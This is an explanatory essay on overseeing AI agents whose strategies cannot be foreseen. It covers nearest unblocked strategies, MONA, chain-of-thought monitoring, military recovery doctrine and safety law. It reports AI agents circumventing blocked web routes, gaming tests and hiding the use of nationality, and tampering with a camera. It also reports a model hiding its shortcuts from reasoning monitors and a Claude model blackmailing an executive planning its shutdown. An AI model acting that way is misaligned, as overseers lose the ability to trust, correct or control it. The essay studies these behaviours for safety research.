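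When programmers block one of an agent's strategies, the agent may turn to the most similar one that is still allowed, which Yudkowsky calls the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. Its programmers penalise this, so it plans to use cocaine instead. They then penalise every drug on the official list of controlled substances, and it looks into inventing a new one.

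The replacement usually resembles the original because of how penalties work. The agent gives each strategy $x$ a score $U(x)$, and the programmers subtract a penalty $P(x)$, which is large for forbidden strategies and zero for all others. The agent then picks the strategy with the highest

$$U(x) - P(x)$$

A strategy just outside the ban is not penalized, and it probably scores well for the same reasons as the banned one. Similarly, when a country bans a drug, chemists often start selling a slightly different molecule that the ban doesn't cover.

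Some domains don't have this problem. In tic-tac-toe, a ban on the centre square can't be circumvented, because anyone can check that none of the other eight squares is equivalent to it. Chess has far too many possible positions to check this way, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers don't need to maintain a list of bad moves.

The argument also assumes that the agent's aim conflicts with the overseer's, so that the overseer would reject some of the agent's highest-scoring strategies. If the highest-scoring strategy is harmless, the ten gaps in the list hardly matter. The aims can conflict even when the agent isn't hostile, as with the happiness AI, which is pursuing exactly the goal its programmers gave it.

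A test in October 2026 showed similar behaviour in real agents. According to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*, the company Trajectory Labs asked 80 agents for the answers to ten mathematics problems that didn't exist. When researchers blocked the agents' unauthorised routes to a real website, the agents kept finding new ones. The test doesn't show how often agents do this in ordinary work, because the task couldn't be completed honestly and a conflict was therefore almost certain.

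Developers do something close to building an agent to maximise something and then penalising its worst ideas, although a reader of the Arbital entry objected that no sensible developer would use such an obviously hopeless design. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) write in *MONA* that developers currently deal with most unwanted behaviour of this kind by noticing it and changing the reward, which works only if someone notices.

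### Narrow the options

An overseer can instead list what the agent may do and block everything else, as Arbital recommends. This blocks harmful strategies that nobody has thought of, and leaving a useful strategy off the list only makes the agent less useful.

In a very strict form of oversight, the overseer writes a mathematical statement, the agent submits a proof, and a simple program checks every step. The overseer sees only the program's verdict, "proved" or "not proved". Twenty verdicts have about a million possible combinations, whereas a 2,000-character page written with 30 symbols could contain any of about 10^2954 texts. If the checker works, the agent can't get it to accept a false statement, so the agent can affect the verdict only by withholding a proof.

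A verdict that a proof is correct can be very valuable, as it was for the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But mathematicians also want the ideas. They adapted the technique behind the result on Erdős's distance problem within a week, which they couldn't have done from the verdict alone. And most of what people want from an agent, such as a marketing plan or a peace proposal, can't be proved correct.

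Looser limits allow more kinds of work. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a data centre's workload and may act freely within a safe range. Anthropic's suspension of live internet access for its internal evaluations is another such limit. Farquhar and colleagues consider these limits sensible only in fairly well-understood settings, where people know which actions are risky and there are few ways to bring about any given outcome.

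The overseer also has to be right about how few options the agent has. Arbital describes this as a central difficulty in building a safe question-answering system, since the options must be few from the system's point of view and people must know that they are. Thompson's evolved circuit shows how easily people could be wrong about this.

### Reward only steps that people can see the point of

In reinforcement learning, an agent sometimes earns a high reward in a way that its designers would not have wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. It is especially hard to detect when it takes several steps that look harmless individually. MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, is meant to remove the incentive for multi-step reward hacking, even when the overseer can't recognise it. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the method works as follows:

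1. The agent takes one step, such as writing a set of tests for a computer program.
2. The overseer, who can be a person or another model, scores the step for what it has achieved and for how much it seems likely to help later. The overseer doesn't wait to see what happens.
3. Training makes steps with high scores more likely.
4. The agent takes its next step. The score for that step has no effect on how training treats the earlier one.

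In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ that leads to the highest total of present and future rewards:

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ sets how much less a later reward counts. MONA replaces the sum over future steps with the overseer's approval, $r^A$:

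$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward. An agent trained in this way gains nothing from a step that prepares a trick for later, unless the overseer likes the look of that step.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments. In the first two, the agents were versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024, and each task had only two steps.

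| Environment | What the designers wanted | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming: write tests, then code that passes them | thorough tests and correct code | correct but trivial tests, and code that failed better tests | lower measured reward, but better code |
| Loans: rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the rewritten text | a decision that ignores nationality | decisions that secretly depended on nationality | about the best score possible without using nationality |
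| Grid: push one block into a hole while a camera watches | one block in the hole | interfered with the camera and scored twice | one block in the hole |

To check whether nationality affected the loan decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the ordinary agent for mentioning nationality, when they meant to penalise this. The agent still used nationality without mentioning it in the text, so the penalty can't have caused the concealment.

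These experiments support the reasoning behind MONA, but they are small, and the researchers designed the environments so that cheating would be rewarded. They also told the programming agent that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for training to improve it. Nobody can infer from two-step tasks how well MONA would work for an agent running a company.

In a further loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish each task and based their approval of the agent's step on the outcome. The agent began to use nationality again. An overseer who wants MONA's protection therefore has to score steps on how sensible they look, without using actual outcomes to correct the scores.

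This is also why MONA gives up strategies that people can't foresee. If approval comes from an observer who gave the queen sacrifice a 10% chance of winning and the obvious move 60%, the moves score 0.1 and 0.6, so training teaches the agent to play the obvious move. This happens even if the sacrifice would really win 80% of the time, which an ordinary program would discover by playing the games out. Farquhar and colleagues accept that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to reach with MONA.

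Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the agent could explain each step before the overseer scores it. An option surprise might then win approval once the overseer saw the idea, but a mechanism surprise usually wouldn't. Explanations also give the agent a way to earn approval by being persuasive, which AI systems are already good at.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. For example, the programming agent could write code that contains the expected answers to the tests. Each step has to be small enough that the overseer can judge it and that it can't do unacceptable damage on its own. Nobody knows how small that is for an agent far more capable than people. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm, which didn't justify the loss of performance.

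### Read the agent's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. A monitor, either a person or another model, can read this text and flag problems. The monitor doesn't need a list of strategies, because an agent that writes "this will pass the check without doing the task" has revealed that it intends to cheat, whatever method it plans to use.

Thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google describes reading its models' reasoning as one of its most effective monitoring techniques. In one passage it quotes, Google's Argon model rejects a trick because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A monitor reading this learns that the model considered cheating, but also that it was thinking about its reputation among researchers.

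Monitoring a model's written reasoning fails if the model can make that reasoning look innocent. In early tests, most models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. Researchers asked them, for instance, to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking managed such tasks only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. Most of the other models stayed below 10%, though one reached 36%. These results are encouraging, but avoiding a word on request is different from hiding a plan, and later models may be better at controlling their reasoning. thezvi interprets Google's report as saying that Argon can often defeat this kind of monitoring when it has a reason to, though its performance on hard tasks suffers somewhat.

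Developers can also damage the method themselves, because the natural response when a monitor catches a model admitting to a shortcut is to penalise it in training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's full report. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would think the penalty had worked. But signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

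If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the unmentioned ones would have gone from about 11 to about 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start. The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released. However, in a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention its shortcuts less often.

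Google therefore avoids training its models directly against its monitors, even though doing so looks like an easy fix. Instead, it has to find out why the model cheats, which is harder.

Training can also have the opposite effect, making a model more open about what influenced its answers. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first taught a model to admit when a hint in the question had influenced its answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They then trained the model on tasks that rewarded it for following wrong hints. Afterwards, 6% of its responses were undetected cheating, compared with 88% for a model that had skipped the first stage of training. The model taught to admit its use of hints still cheated often, but it usually said so, which gives an overseer a way to detect the cheating.

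All of this depends on models continuing to reason in words, because a monitor can't read reasoning that a model never writes down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) quoted a report that OpenAI's Astra would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of written thoughts.

### Prepare to detect and recover

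Armies have long had to deal with strategies they didn't foresee. Meir Finkel, an Israeli colonel who ran a department for developing military doctrine, thinks armies rely too much on predicting the next war. He argues that surprise is inevitable and that they should prepare to recover from it. He studies seven cases in his book *On Flexibility*, which Marcus (2014) reviews.

Finkel grades how well an army recovers. In the best result, the army recovers completely and finds a way to hit back. The next best is to neutralise the damage without hitting back, and the third is to reduce it. An army that can't reduce the damage has failed.

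He counts four of the seven cases as successes, including Germany's responses to the Soviet T-34 tank and to British radar-jamming foil. Another is Israel's response to the Egyptian anti-tank weapons that surprised its armoured units in 1973. The Israelis had little variety in their own weapons, but commanders on the ground were used to improvising and changed their tactics fairly quickly. One of the failures is the Soviet army in Afghanistan, whose rigid doctrine and strict chain of command kept soldiers from acting on what they were learning.

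Finkel's cases suggest that an organisation can prepare for surprises without knowing what they will be, by letting the people who first see a problem respond to it. But seven cases that he chose himself can't show how often armies recover, and Marcus would have liked more examples from guerrilla wars. Recovering from a surprise also doesn't guarantee winning, since Germany recovered from both the tank and the foil but lost the war.

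The same idea applies to whole societies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records and can work on paper for a week will cope better with a cyberattack, a flood or a faulty update, and its managers don't have to guess which one is coming. However, the hospital has to pay for equipment and training it hardly ever uses.

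Recovery can start only after somebody notices the problem. If harm doubles every week, a problem found after ten weeks has done about 500 times as much harm as one found after a week. Anthropic took ten weeks to discover Claude's false police tip, but fortunately that kind of harm doesn't grow.

OpenAI was quicker to act in July 2026, when it took an unreleased model offline because of unexpected behaviour and built new safeguards before using it again. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praises that decision but warns against relying on such repairs. A company that only patches each incident, instead of using it to look for the underlying fault in its model, is "sitting on a time bomb", thezvi writes. This is the nearest unblocked strategy problem again, because the company is adding to its list after each surprise.

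An overseer can't plan to recover from a surprise if the first one is decisive. Finkel lists France's response to the German invasion of 1940 among the failures to recover, and France had only about six weeks before it signed an armistice.

### What do safety rules assume?

Developers' safety frameworks list risks in advance. Google's framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; and AI research and misalignment, according to thezvi. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish such a framework. According to BillTrack50, it must cover potential catastrophic risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

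Naming a risk is less restrictive than listing strategies. "Cyberattack" covers every way of breaking into a computer, including ways nobody has thought of yet. But to find out whether a model could carry one out, a developer has to test something specific. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on threat models for each of its main risks, but these descriptions of how the harm might come about can contain only routes that somebody has imagined.

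Frameworks also change slowly. Developers in California have to review theirs once a year, as AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains. Every three months, they must also send the state an assessment of the risks from their internal use of models, which is useful because unreleased models can cause surprises too.

Incident reports can cover risks that nobody named in advance. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give them 72 hours. New York will also let members of the public file reports, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. This could help when an outsider,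 such as a police officer reading tips, is the first to notice something odd.

However, each New York report must explain why the event counts as a critical safety incident. That definition was written in advance, so a strange event that does little damage may not qualify, even if it is the first sign of something worse. The deadlines also can't speed up detection, because they start only once the developer knows about the incident. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after finding it. That would have met a 15-day deadline and missed a 72-hour one, but most of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip, when neither deadline would have started.

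### Would good aims make foresight unnecessary?

If an agent shares its overseer's aims, the overseer doesn't need to list its strategies in advance, because the unforeseen ones are good ideas that the overseer didn't have. Similarly, a passenger going to the airport doesn't give the driver a list of forbidden turns.

Arbital similarly argues that if programmers could give an agent a complete understanding of what people value, they could rule out every harmful strategy at once by telling it to do a task but not in any bad way. Providing that understanding is difficult. The single word "poisonous" describes a set of molecules so irregular that nobody could define it with a few examples, and Yudkowsky thinks that human values are at least as complicated.

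Some experiments suggest that being unable to list an agent's strategies in advance may be less of an obstacle to oversight than it sounds. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 study in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it became nasty in general. Yudkowsky and others saw this as surprisingly good news. If a model can pick up a general idea of badness from one bad habit, it might also pick up a general idea of goodness from a few good ones, without being taught every case.

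In August 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that they had trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The model cheated on tests but otherwise behaved as well as the normal version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and let it see the grader, they could get it to do things it had refused. An overseer who had seen only the ungraded conversations would have thought its aims were fine.

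So good aims help an overseer only if the overseer knows that the agent has them, and behaviour in tests is weak evidence of that. In another Anthropic study, from July 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first never resorted to blackmail in a scenario that tempted it to. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку* reports that the researchers then suppressed the model's internal patterns for "fake" and "made up". In some runs, the model then blackmailed the executive who was planning to shut it down, which showed that its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test.

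An agent can also have mostly good aims and still cheat occasionally. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time in 25 scenarios designed to measure this, the lowest rate of any model tested. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. If a thousand agents each faced ten such scenarios a day, a 0.8% rate would mean about 80 cases of cheating a day.

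Overseers may eventually learn more from looking inside a model than from watching its behaviour. The method from the July study also revealed the hidden goal of a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, because patterns for ideas such as "secretly" and "fraud" were active even when it handled ordinary requests. But the researchers had planted that goal themselves, so they knew what to look for.
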